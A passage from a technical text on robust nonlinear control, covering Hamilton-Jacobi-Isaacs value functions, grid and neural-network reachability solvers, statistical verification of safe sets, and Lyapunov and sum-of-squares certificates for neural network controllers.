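In the linear game, the value function was quadratic and a Riccati equation gave its coefficients. To see what changes, take one state with a cubic term,

$$\dot x=x^3+u+w,$$

and the same cost as before, the integral of $x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2$, with $\gamma=2$. The controller minimises this cost, and the HJI equation for an unlimited time is

$$0=\min_u\max_w\bigl[x^2+u^2-4w^2+V'(x)\,(x^3+u+w)\bigr].$$

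The best choices are $u=-V'/2$ and $w=V'/8$. Substituting them gives

$$\tfrac{3}{16}V'^2-x^3\,V'-x^2=0.$$

At each $x$ this is an ordinary quadratic equation for the single number $V'(x)$. The root that stabilises the plant gives the control

$$u=-\tfrac43\Bigl(x^3+x\sqrt{x^4+\tfrac34}\Bigr).$$

Integrating $V'$ gives a value function that contains a square root and a logarithm. It behaves like $1.15\,x^2$ near zero and like $1.33\,x^4$ far from zero, so no quadratic function can represent it. The table compares the exact control with the one we get by dropping $x^3$ from the model.

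| $x$ | Outward push $x^3$ | Inward control, exact | Inward control, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.10 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 21.6 | 2.31 |

The two controllers are almost identical near the target. At $x=2$ the linear controller cannot overcome the outward push, and even without a disturbance it fails for any $x$ above 1.07.

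The bound on the gain from the linear game carries over to nonlinear plants. It holds whenever a nonnegative function $V$ with $V(0)=0$ satisfies

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le\gamma^2w^2-x^2-u^2$$

for every state and disturbance. Tedrake calls such a condition a dissipation inequality. It does not require the exact solution of the HJI equation, since any function that satisfies the inequality is enough. The hard part is finding one.

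With two state variables, the HJI equation is still one equation at each point, but it now has two unknowns, $\partial V/\partial x_1$ and $\partial V/\partial x_2$. The only other information is that both are slopes of the same function $V$, which ties each point to its neighbours, so we have to solve for the whole function at once. The equation is now a partial differential equation, with no general closed-form solution.

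For smooth problems, an approximate method from the 1960s expands $V$ as a power series. The quadratic terms come from a Riccati equation, and the terms of each higher degree are then found by solving linear equations. *Scalable Computation of H∞ Energy Functions for Polynomial Control-Affine Systems* (Corbin and Kramer, 2024) applies this method to H-infinity equations of the type above for a model with 1,080 state variables. The series describes the value function near the operating point. In the cubic example, it converges only for $|x|$ up to about 0.93, and adding terms does not help beyond that. A power series also cannot reproduce a kink, so the method does not suit the collision game.

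### The size of the grid

A grid solver stores $V$ at regularly spaced states. At each time step it estimates the slopes from neighbouring points, evaluates $H$ and updates every value. The table shows the memory for one copy of $V$ with 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per point.

| State variables | Example | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 8 MB |
| 6 | Two aircraft, separate coordinates | 8 TB |
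| 13 | Quadrotor | $8\times10^{26}$ bytes |

The quadrotor's 13 variables are its position, velocity and rotation rates, plus four numbers for its orientation. Storing its table would take about 80 trillion drives of 10 terabytes each. Robot arms also reach the limit quickly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts at least two state variables per joint, so an arm with three joints needs at least six.

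Computing time grows faster than memory as the grid gets finer, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Halving the spacing multiplies computing time by 16 for three state variables and by 128 for six.

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three state variables interactively, and found four or five slow but feasible. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues solved a tracking problem for an underwater vehicle with six state variables in *OptimizedDP* (2022). With only 25 grid points per axis, the computation took 24 hours on a desktop processor. With 100 points per axis, the same method would need about 16,000 times as much work and take about 45 years. They regard six variables as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory.

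Graphics processors can now solve small problems very quickly. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve the two-aircraft game in 9 milliseconds with 51 points per axis. A robot could therefore recompute its tube many times per second as the wind or the obstacles change, instead of relying on a table computed before the mission. A pursuit game with four state variables takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 220 milliseconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen call four variables the ceiling for their method and write that "we only move the constants". With 100 points per axis, a computer with a thousand times the speed and memory could handle only one or two more state variables.

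Some methods avoid the grid and compute $V$ at one state at a time. According to Park and Osher's *Scalable Fixed-Point Framework for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2026), these generally work only for particular classes of problem and often need convexity or some other special structure. Weekly and Bayen describe recent methods that replace the plant with a linear one and treat the difference between the two as an extra adversary. The resulting guarantee is safe but becomes pessimistic where the plant is far from linear. Neural solvers store $V$ in a network's weights instead of a table.

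### Splitting the problem into parts

Relative coordinates reduced the two-aircraft game from six variables to three without any loss, because neither the relative motion nor the collision depends on the pair's overall position or heading. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses this reduction to check solutions of the six-variable version against the three-variable one.

They also note that exact methods can go beyond a few dimensions only if the dynamics split into subsystems whose motion does not depend on each other's states. Whether the separate solutions combine exactly also depends on the inputs and on what counts as a failure.

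The simplest case is a set of independent games. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies several pairs of evaders and pursuers, each pair with two state variables. The whole system fails if any pair fails, so its value is exactly the lowest of the pairs' values. Twenty-five pairs have 50 state variables in total, but 25 tables with 10,000 entries each describe the value function completely.

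This fails when one evader faces two pursuers. Escaping one may require a left turn and escaping the other a right turn. The state is then outside both separate tubes, but the evader cannot avoid a collision. The lowest of the separate values therefore marks some unsafe states as safe.

Adding altitude causes the opposite error. Aircraft collide only if they are close horizontally and vertically at the same moment. Suppose each aircraft controls its climb and its turns independently, and we compute one tube for horizontal closeness and another for vertical closeness. Every dangerous state lies in both tubes. A safe state may also lie in both, for example if the adversary can force horizontal closeness after one second and vertical closeness after five, but never both at once. The overlap is therefore a safe bound but may be larger than necessary.

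When a large problem can't be split exactly, Mitchell and colleagues suggest projecting it onto several smaller sets of variables. The projection can only enlarge the tube, so it is also conservative. Whether the enlarged tube is useful depends on the plant. If it covers most of the states in which the aircraft normally flies, the safety filter will intervene almost constantly.

### From a grid solution to a proof

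The theorem describes the tube exactly, but the solver only approximates it on a grid. Mitchell and colleagues designed the solver for accuracy rather than conservative bounds, and they warn that "the error may be of either sign". If the computed tube is slightly too small, some states from which the other aircraft can force a collision are classified as safe.

For two identical aircraft, game theory gives exact points on the edge of the tube, so we can measure the error in the computed $V$. Mitchell evaluated $V$ at almost 240,000 of these points, where it should be zero. With about 100 grid points per axis, the average error was 0.004 and the largest was 0.28, compared with a collision radius of 5. The program was least accurate near the sharp edge at the front of the tube.

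Most plants have no exact solution to compare with, and comparing two programs is a weak substitute. Weekly and Bayen's tube for the four-variable game was about 7 per cent smaller than the one from an established solver, mainly because of two reasonable choices, the amount of numerical smoothing and the treatment of the grid's outer boundary. Once both programs used the same settings, their results agreed to within 0.6 per cent. That agreement shows the programs implement the same approximation, but it does not measure the approximation's error.

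A proof needs a bound on the error. If the computed $V$ differs from the true one by at most $e$ everywhere, the states with $V\le e$ include the whole true tube. One way to get such a bound is to check how well the computed function satisfies the HJI equation. Givens and colleagues prove a result for neural networks that applies to any smooth function $V$. Suppose that $V$ equals $g$ at $\tau=0$, never exceeds $g$, and satisfies

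$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}-H(x,\nabla V)\le\delta$$

at every state and time up to $T$. Then the states with $V\le\delta T$ contain the true tube. For the two-aircraft game with $T=2.6$ and $\delta=0.01$, it is enough to raise the threshold from 0 to 0.026.

The inequality has to hold between the grid points as well as on them. The engineer must therefore turn the table into a smooth function and bound the left-hand side over every cell, which is likely to be hardest near the kinks. Testing many random states gives only a statistical estimate. Mitchell and colleagues mention another family of grid methods, from viability theory, that is guaranteed to overestimate or underestimate the tube. These methods locate its edge only to the nearest grid cell, and they need similar amounts of time and memory, so they do not make larger plants easier to handle.

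## Learned approximations of the worst case for a quadrotor, a network and a model car

No computer could store the value function on a grid for a quadrotor with 13 state variables, but a neural network can approximate it with far fewer numbers. The networks that Givens and colleagues train for such a quadrotor have roughly half a million weights, which take up about 2 megabytes. The designer chooses the network's size, which need not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. But nobody knows in advance whether half a million weights are enough, or whether training will find values for them that give a good approximation.

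### Training on the equation itself

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced the standard method, DeepReach, in 2021. The network takes a state $x$ and the remaining time $\tau$ and returns an estimate of $V(x,\tau)$. Software can differentiate the network exactly, so its slopes are available at any state without neighbouring grid points. The HJI equation from the collision game then provides the training signal. With $g$ again as the safety margin, we can write it as

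$$\max\Bigl\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial\tau}-H(x,\nabla V),\;V-g(x)\Bigr\}=0.$$

For an imperfect network, the left-hand side is not zero, and its value is called the residual. DeepReach computes the residual at thousands of random states and times, then adjusts the weights to reduce its average size, so nobody has to supply correct values of $V$. Training starts near $\tau=0$, where $V=g$, and gradually includes longer times.

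A small average residual does not guarantee the right solution. In the trolley example, a zigzag satisfied the equation everywhere except at its corners, and random samples almost never land exactly on a corner. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Contract2Reach* that the original DeepReach converged to a non-physical solution for a drone that only moves up and down. It classified nearly every state as safe, but 81 per cent of those states led to a crash under the network's own controller.

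Later versions add simulated runs to the training data. DeepReach-MPC, from 2025, uses a planner to control the plant from sampled states and trains the network on the margins the planner achieves. MADR extends this to problems with an adversary. Both still depend on the network's slopes, which can be wrong even when its values are nearly right. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to the value changes it by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 1.

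### Working backwards in windows

Feng and colleagues train without these slopes. They replace the HJI equation with a version for short time steps, which resembles the robust Bellman equation. Let $V_n(x)$ be the lowest margin over the next $n$ steps when both sides play their best. Then

$$V_0(x)=g(x),\qquad V_{n+1}(x)=\min\Bigl\{g(x),\;\max_u\min_d V_n(x')\Bigr\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state after control $u$ and disturbance $d$. They divide the time horizon into windows, give each window its own networks, and train the last window first. A test lasting 8 seconds, for example, has 160 steps in 16 windows. Training a window involves four operations:

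1. Probe the extreme actions. For each input in turn, compute the next state with that input at its upper limit and at its lower limit, and compare the two values. If full thrust leads to a value of 0.42 and no thrust to 0.35, the controller should choose full thrust. An adversary's input gets the opposite choice.
2. Train a policy network to imitate these choices, giving less weight to near-ties.
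3. Train the value network. Half of its targets come from a single step with the probed actions, and half from simulated runs of a few steps with the policy network.
4. Correct the finished window. Simulate runs to the end of the window, record the lowest margin in each, and retrain on the results. States that the network classified as safe but that led to failure get extra weight. Then freeze the networks and use them as the starting point for the preceding window.

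The first three operations alternate as training moves back through the window.

Probing needs only two evaluations per input, so with 79 inputs, 158 evaluations replace a search through about $6\times10^{23}$ combinations of extreme actions. Probing works for the same reason as the hard turns in the collision game.

However, extreme actions are optimal only in continuous time. With finite steps, an intermediate action may be better, so restricting the controller to extremes makes the result conservative, while restricting the adversary to them can make it optimistic. Very short steps reduce this problem, but they make the two probed values so similar that small errors in the network can reverse the comparison. Shorter steps also give errors more chances to build up. In a test with two cars, the policy succeeded in 99.7 per cent of runs with steps of 0.05 seconds and in 82 per cent with steps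 of 0.025 seconds.

The windows contributed most to that success rate. The rate fell to 9.3 per cent when a single network covered the whole horizon, and was 65.6 per cent without the final correction.

### Low percentages on the quadrotor

In the quadrotor test, the drone approaches a wall with an opening one metre square. For one second it must avoid the wall, keep moving forward, and stay within limits on its speed and rotation. After about an hour of training, the network classified 3.73 per cent of the state space as safe, and 3.65 per cent passed a statistical check. Feng and colleagues could not verify any part of the safe sets from DeepReach-MPC or ISAACS, a method based on adversarial reinforcement learning. ISAACS classified 68 per cent of the states as safe, but its policy did not succeed from any of them.

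The low percentages mostly reflect how the test draws its starting states. It samples rotation rates of up to 5 radians per second about each axis, but the limit is 4.5, so about 27 per cent of uniformly random states already break it. For many others, gravity makes a violation unavoidable. A drone that starts upside down with no vertical speed exceeds the limit of 2 metres per second after falling for 0.2 seconds. Even at the highest permitted rotation rate, it cannot complete a quarter-turn in that time, and before it has turned that far, its thrust only pushes it down.

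A more useful measure is how much of the truly safe set the verified set covers. No exact solution is available for comparison, but the learned policy succeeded from 4.8 per cent of random states, so the verified set is about a quarter smaller than the set from which the policy works. A carefully tuned planner that simulates many random control sequences succeeded from only 2.1 per cent.

The two-car test has a similar oddity. Two cars approach each other on a road partly blocked by a stranded vehicle, and one of them must give way early. From 100,000 starts that resemble normal traffic, the policy failed 286 times. Feng and colleagues report this as a false-positive rate of 100 per cent, meaning that the network had classified the starting states of all the failed runs as safe. But it had classified every start as safe, so a single failure would have given the same rate. Neither baseline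 succeeded from more than 4 per cent of the same starts.

Only 3.76 per cent of the whole state space is verified for the two cars. In most random states, the cars face away from their goals or head for an obstacle too fast to stop.

### What "verified" means

To verify a set, Feng and colleagues keep only the states whose learned value exceeds a threshold, simulate runs from random states among them, and count the failures. A set passes if the results show, with a confidence of $1-10^{-10}$, that at most 1 per cent of its states lead to a violation. For this, 2,300 independent runs without a failure are enough, because if more than 1 per cent of the set were unsafe, the chance that all of them would succeed would be below one in ten billion. The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables, so the check is practical even for systems with too many variables for a grid.

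The confidence applies to the 1 per cent limit on unsafe states, so the verified set may still contain some, and the check does not show where they are. In 13 dimensions, a box that spans 70 per cent of each variable's range contains only about 1 per cent of the total volume, so the unsafe 1 per cent could, in principle, include most of the states in which the drone normally flies. The result also applies to states drawn at random from the set, which is not how a real drone visits them. Engineers could partly address this by sampling from recorded flights, but the guarantee would then hold only for flights like those.

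Contract2Reach's tests show that a method can score well by volume and still make large errors. On a plant with 40 state variables, DeepReach-MPC had the best scores by volume, and only 0.25 per cent of its positive classifications were wrong. Lee and colleagues then compared the learned boundary with the exact one on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. DeepReach-MPC had the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices, including nine where it had none. Contract2Reach had the wrong number on 27, although a larger share of its positive classifications, 3 per cent, were wrong.

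### Most of the large tests have no adversary

The method can handle disturbances, but several of Feng and colleagues' tests do not include any.

| Test | State variables | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor and gate | 13 | none |
| Two cars in a narrow passage | 10 | none |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 and 80 | none |
| Robot and pedestrian | 4 | the pedestrian |
| Two pursuers and an evader | 10 | the evader |
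| Model car | 7, plus an image of the track | sideways drift and weakened controls |

In the first three tests, the problem reduces to finding the best control for one known plant. The verified quadrotor set therefore describes how the controller performs on the nominal model and does not account for wind gusts or errors in the drone's mass.

In the other three tests the adversary is learned, so simulated runs give an optimistic bound, because a better opponent might do more damage. In the pursuit game, the pursuers are the controller. They caught an evader that used a standard planner in 88 per cent of runs, but caught the learned evader in only 42 per cent. An engineer who had tested only against the planner would have greatly overestimated the pursuers, and an even better evader may exist.

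In the pedestrian game, the network wrongly classified 206 of 20,000 states as safe, compared with 1,569 for a grid solver. But each method's test used an adversary derived from that method's own value function. The comparison therefore shows how well each method's values agree with its own policies, not which method is closer to the true worst case.

Li and colleagues built a 50-variable game from 25 independent pairs, and this game does have a real adversary. In simulation, 96.4 per cent of the states that their network classified as safe stayed safe. The simulated adversary was again taken from the same network.

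The 80-state benchmark also splits into small parts. It has one "publisher" variable $x_0$ and 79 "subscribers", each with its own control $u_i$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5. In the form that Lee and colleagues give for 40 variables, the dynamics are

$$\dot x_0=-0.5\,x_0,\qquad \dot x_i=-x_0-0.5\,x_i+0.4\,u_i-20\,x_0^2\,x_i.$$

The controller must bring $x_0^2$ plus the average of the $x_i^2$ below $0.25^2$ within one second. The publisher does not depend on anything else, so we can compute its whole path in advance. Each subscriber then follows its own linear equation with one unknown. At any time $s$ its control can place it anywhere within a distance $d(s)$ of the point $\bar x_i(s)$ that it would reach without control. The best choice is the point nearest zero, so the smallest achievable total is

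$$x_0(s)^2+\frac1{79}\sum_{i=1}^{79}\max\bigl\{0,\;|\bar x_i(s)|-d(s)\bigr\}^2.$$

Searching over the single number $s$ gives the exact answer for any starting state.

This makes the benchmark a good test of accuracy, since the network does not use the structure and we can check every answer. Feng and colleagues' networks misclassified 2.3 per cent of the states that cannot reach the target with 40 variables, and 2.1 per cent with 80. Errors in the other direction were below 0.04 per cent. DeepReach-MPC did almost equally well, with 2.6 and 2.1 per cent. But the problem is smooth and highly structured, so these results are weak evidence of how either method would handle 80 variables that all affect one another.

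### Errors on the safe side only

DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only positive ones make the safe set too large. The trolley, which an adversary can push at a speed of up to 1, shows the difference. Its margin is $g=1-|x|$, and the true value function is $V=1-|x|-\tau$, so after half a second the safe positions are those with $|x|<0.5$. Now compare two approximations:

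$$1-|x|-0.9\,\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-|x|-1.1\,\tau.$$

Their residuals are 0.1 and $-0.1$, so they are equally good by DeepReach's measure. But the first classifies positions up to 0.55 as safe, including some that are unsafe, while the second classifies only positions up to 0.45 as safe.

The second function is a subsolution, meaning that it never exceeds $g$ and that $\partial V/\partial\tau-H$ is never positive. A standard comparison theorem shows that a subsolution never exceeds the true value function, so its tube contains the true tube.

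In November 2026, Givens and colleagues published ConDR, which trains a network towards a subsolution. They write the value function as $g$ minus $\tau$ times a positive network output, so it cannot exceed $g$, whatever the weights are. A penalty then pushes $\partial V/\partial\tau-H$ down to a small negative target $-\epsilon$. With this penalty alone, the network in one test learned a function that classifies every state as unsafe, which is also a subsolution. They therefore add a term that raises the value function until it meets either the target or $g$.

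They prove that the exact solution of the shifted problem, $V_\epsilon$, satisfies

$$V-\epsilon\,\tau\;\le\;V_\epsilon\;\le\;V,$$

so it is always safe and never too low by more than $\epsilon\tau$. The margin also covers some model error. The second trolley function, for example, is the exact answer for an adversary with a speed of 1.1.

The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, but it applies to the exact solution, not the trained network. A guarantee for the network requires a bound on the residual at every state and time, as in the two-aircraft game. Givens and colleagues instead checked 200,000 random points. ConDR violated one of the inequalities at 1 to 3 per cent of them, compared with 25 to 52 per cent for DeepReach and MADR. Such sampling supports the same kind of statistical statement as Feng and colleagues' verification.

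They also used each network as a safety filter for a simple controller.

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables | 21.5% collided | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Only the aircraft tests include an adversary, which comes from a separately trained DeepReach network. They are also the only tests in which every starting state was known to be safe, so every collision in them was avoidable. With six variables, ConDR's value function was below the true one at 99 per cent of states, but 7.8 per cent of runs still ended in a collision. This is probably because the filter also uses the network's slopes to choose its escape manoeuvre, and a conservative safe set does not help if the manoeuvre is poor.

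An engineer could also make DeepReach more cautious after training by raising the threshold at which the filter takes over. When Givens and colleagues set the thresholds so that each method missed at most 1 per cent of the unsafe states, ConDR's tube was 2 per cent smaller than DeepReach's with three variables and slightly larger with six. The difference was clearer in flight, where DeepReach and MADR could also avoid all collisions with three variables, but only by intervening 60 to 80 per cent more often than ConDR.

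### A convergence proof for the scheme

Contract2Reach comes with a proof that its equations lead to the right solution. It computes the value function one time slice at a time, starting from the end. If $V^{+}$ is the slice already computed, the next one satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Bigl\{g(x),\;(1-\beta)\,V^{+}(x)+\beta\,\max_u V\bigl(x+h f(x,u)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $h$ is a short time step and $\beta$ depends on the ratio of the two step sizes. In the experiments $\beta=0.8$. Each pass through the equation shrinks the error by at least this factor, just as the discount factor did in robust value iteration, but here future safety is not discounted. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solutions of these equations converge to the viscosity solution as both step sizes go to zero.

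The proof covers plants without a disturbance and applies to the equations rather than to the networks that approximate their solutions. A separate bound limits the effect of fitting errors, but it is weak. If every fit is within 0.01 of its target at every state, the resulting controller's value in a single slice may be wrong by up to 0.4. For comparison, the obstacle in the quadrotor test has a radius of 0.5 metres. The errors were much smaller in practice, but only testing can show that.

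### Safety filters on two cars

The model car is the only test by Feng and colleagues with both an adversary and real hardware. The network receives a $128\times128$-pixel overhead image of the track, along with the car's speed, steering and other measurements. For each command in a batch of candidates, the filter predicts the next state under the learned worst disturbance and checks that the value does not fall too fast. It then picks the acceptable command closest to the ordinary controller's, or switches to the learned avoidance policy if no command is acceptable.

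In simulation, the filtered car averaged more than 9 metres per second and had no collisions in 50 runs of 40 seconds, on either the training tracks or new ones. Without the filter, 56 per cent of runs on the training tracks and 48 per cent on the new ones ended in a collision. Fifty runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6 per cent. With the filter, a real model car completed ten laps of a new track at about 1 metre per second without a collision. Without the filter, it crashed three times in the first lap.

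The real car had a delay of about 50 milliseconds and did not match the simulator exactly. Feng and colleagues credit the adversarial training for the filter's tolerance of these differences. That is plausible, but they compared the filter with an unfiltered controller that followed the racing line at full speed. A filter trained without an adversary might have done just as well at that speed.

Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained such a filter with no disturbance in the model and tested it on a custom drive-by-wire car. They wanted more training states near the edge of the safe set, where errors matter most and random samples are rare. A car that only just stays on the track is moving parallel to the track's edge when it touches it, so they started from such points and computed the car's path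 backwards in time. With a small network and a short training run, this reduced the failure rate from 66 to 30 per cent. With longer training, the gap narrowed and the failure rate fell to about 8 per cent.

A driver tried to race the car around an oval on a closed course while the filter adjusted the commands, taking about 3 milliseconds per adjustment. The filter slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second before the turns and changed the steering by up to 34 degrees, and the car stayed on the track. Dallas and colleagues had no exact safe set to compare with the learned one, so they used a larger DeepReach network as the reference. That comparison would not reveal any error that both networks share.

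## Feedback loops with a neural network controller

Sampled runs can show that most of a learned safe set is safe, but they cannot rule out exceptions. We can rule them out with a certificate, which is a function whose properties, once checked at every state in a region, prove a guarantee for the whole region. As in the nonlinear game, the certificate doesn't have to solve the HJI equation exactly, but if it doesn't, the bound on the worst case may be much more conservative than the exact answer. This approach also works when the controller is a neural network.

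### A function that can only decrease

Take a pendulum that a motor at the pivot balances upright. Let $\theta$ be its angle from upright and $\omega$ its rate of rotation. In suitable units,

$$\dot\theta=\omega,\qquad \dot\omega=\sin\theta+m\,u,\qquad u=-3\theta-2\omega,$$

where $m$ is the actuator error from Doyle's example and may be anything from 0.8 to 1.2.

A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. Its robust form has to decrease for every member of the uncertainty set. We try

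$$V=(\theta+\omega)^2+3.5\,\theta^2.$$

For angles up to half a turn, $\sin\theta$ equals $s\,\theta$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-2(3m-s)\,\theta^2+(9+2s-10m)\,\theta\omega-(4m-2)\,\omega^2.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $m$ and $s$, so we only need to check the four corners of their ranges. At the hardest corner, $m=0.8$ and $s=1$, it equals $-2.8\,\theta^2+3\,\theta\omega-1.2\,\omega^2$. This is negative except at the target, because $3^2$ is less than $4\times2.8\times1.2$. So $V$ decreases for every permitted $m$, even if $m$ changes from one instant to the next.

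All states with $V<3.5\,\pi^2\approx34.5$ have angles below half a turn. A trajectory that starts in one of these states cannot leave the set, because leaving would require $V$ to rise, and it must return to upright. These states therefore belong to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the plant reaches its target. The region includes a pendulum released at rest 158 degrees from upright, but only if the motor can deliver about eight times gravity's maximum torque.

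With this $V$, the proof works only for $m$ above 0.77. Close to upright, the loop is stable for any constant $m$ above one third, and we might be able to prove that with another function. Failing to find a function that works, even after a long search, does not show that the plant is unstable.

A similar inequality bounds the effect of a disturbance. Let $m=1$ and add a torque $w$ to the equation for $\dot\omega$. The same $V$ then satisfies

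$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le\gamma^2w^2-\theta^2-\omega^2$$

with $\gamma=1.35$, as long as the angle stays below half a turn. This is the dissipation inequality from the nonlinear game, and it limits the gain from $w$ to the state to 1.35. For small motions, the exact gain is 0.64. Engineers call a plant with such an inequality dissipative and call $V$ its storage function.

In older methods, the designer constructs a Lyapunov function by hand for a plant of a special form. Backstepping requires the variables to form a chain in which each drives the one before it. For the pendulum, we first pretend that we can set $\omega$ directly and choose $\omega=-\theta$. We then penalise the mismatch $\theta+\omega$, which leads to a function like the one above. Sliding mode control uses a switching torque larger than any disturbance to push the state onto the line $\theta+\omega=0$, and the state then slides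 along the line to the target. The basic form of sliding mode control requires every disturbance to enter where the control does, and many robots meet neither this requirement nor the one for backstepping.

### Correcting the network's output

If we already have a robust Lyapunov function, we can let a network choose the actions without analysing the network. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, start from a linear robust design, which supplies a quadratic $V$. At each state they compute the set of actions for which

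$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le-\alpha V$$

under every permitted disturbance. If the network's proposal lies outside this set, the controller uses the nearest action inside it.

For the pendulum, let $\theta=0.5$, $\omega=0$ and $\alpha=0.5$, with a disturbance torque $w$ of at most 0.2. Then $V=1.125$ and $dV/dt=0.48+u+w$. The worst disturbance is $w=0.2$, so $u$ must be at most $-1.24$. A proposed $u$ of $-2$ stays unchanged, while a proposed $u$ of $-1$ becomes $-1.24$.

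The set is never empty, because it always contains the original linear controller's action. It is also convex, and the computation needed to find the nearest action grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. In tests that included a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor and a small power grid, Donti and colleagues found that the corrected networks stayed stable under worst-case disturbances and performed better on average than standard robust controllers. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produced unstable policies.

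The guarantee depends on the linear design. The method treats the plant's nonlinearity as part of the disturbance, so a strongly nonlinear plant needs a large disturbance set. A suitable quadratic $V$ may then not exist. The set of actions also does not account for the actuator's limits, so a saturated motor might not deliver the torque the correction requires.

### Replacing each neuron by an inequality

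To analyse a network as it stands, we need to describe its neurons. The most common type, the ReLU, outputs $\eta=\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. Its output always lies between 0 and $z$, so

$$\eta\,(z-\eta)\ge0.$$

This is a quadratic constraint. The pendulum proof used one too, when it replaced $\sin\theta$ by $s\,\theta$.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, show how such inequalities lead to a certificate for a linear plant. They look for a positive definite matrix $P$ and one multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ per neuron such that $V=x^{\mathsf T}Px$ satisfies

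$$V(x^+)-\rho^2\,V(x)+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\eta_i\,(z_i-\eta_i)\;\le\;0$$

for all values of $x$ and $\eta$, where $x^+$ is the next state and $\rho<1$. The sum is never negative in the real loop, so $V$ shrinks by at least the factor $\rho^2$ at every step. Every term is quadratic, which turns the search into a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that standard software solves. The multipliers play much the same role as the rescaling matrices in $\mu$.

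The test is cautious because it allows each neuron to output anything between 0 and $z$, independently of the others. Take the unstable plant $x^+=1.2\,x+u$ with the two-neuron controller

$$u=-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x).$$

This controller is $u=-x$, so the actual loop is $x^+=0.2\,x$. But the inequalities also allow both neurons to output zero, which leaves the unstable loop $x^+=1.2\,x$, so no $P$ can pass the test. The same happens for every unstable plant if the control comes only through neurons described in this way. Calafiore and El Ghaoui's controller also includes a direct linear term, which can stabilise the plant when the neurons output zero. We could also add inequalities that link the neurons.

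Integral quadratic constraints require the inequality to hold only when summed over time. They can describe components with memory, such as delays, and may give less conservative results. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, use quadratic constraints when the network is part of the plant's model rather than the controller. They write each nonlinear term as an uncertain matrix times its input, which makes the design problem convex but the result more conservative.

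Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, checked the same controller and storage function for a pendulum in two ways. With quadratic constraints for the sine and the motor's saturation, they could certify an area of 0.16 in the plane of angle and rotation rate. A program that used the actual functions certified an area of 8.2, which is 51 times as large, but it took nine minutes instead of about two seconds.

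### Writing a polynomial as squares

Sum-of-squares programming can keep the exact description. A polynomial cannot be negative if it is a sum of squares, as in

$$x^4-2x^2y+2y^2=(x^2-y)^2+y^2.$$

To find a polynomial Lyapunov function, we search for coefficients that make both $V$ and its rate of decrease sums of squares. This is again a convex problem. A polynomial of degree $2k$ in $n$ variables is a sum of squares exactly when we can write it as $\beta^{\mathsf T}W\beta$, where $\beta$ lists all monomials up to degree $k$ and the symmetric matrix $W$ has no negative eigenvalues.

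Extra terms can restrict the proof to a region. For the loop $\dot x=-2x+x^3$ from the chapter on aircraft, $V=x^2$ gives

$$-\frac{dV}{dt}=2x^2\,(2-x^2).$$

This is a square times a factor that is positive for $|x|<\sqrt2$, so it proves recovery from exactly the right set of states.

The matrix $W$ has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows. For ten state variables and degree 4, it has 66 rows. For eighty state variables and degree 6, it has 91,881 rows and more than four billion distinct entries.

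Neurons count as variables too. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, describes a ReLU exactly by

$$\eta\ge0,\qquad \eta\ge z,\qquad \eta\,(\eta-z)=0,$$

and searches for a $V$ that may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state. The decrease condition also involves all these quantities at the next step. With ten states, one input and 100 neurons, there are 222 variables, so $W$ has 223 rows at degree 2 and 24,976 at degree 4. Korda reports examples with up to 50 state variables and several hundred neurons. The networks are given in advance, and the plants must be polynomial.

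The method cannot certify some polynomials that are never negative, such as $x^4y^2+x^2y^4+1-3x^2y^2$, because they are not sums of squares. Raising the degree can help, but some stable polynomial plants have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Common smooth activations such as tanh are not polynomial, so they need an inexact description. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* by designing two activations that behave like common smooth ones but have exact polynomial descriptions.

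A successful search can also be misread. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) gives an example in which the unstable system $x^+=2x$ passes a local version of the test on $|x|\le\tfrac12$. The function $V=\tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$ is never negative and decreases at every step, but it has a peak at the target instead of a minimum, so it decreases as the state moves away. A second check is needed to confirm that a set of the form $V\le c$ surrounds the target and lies inside the region.

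### Checking the network box by box

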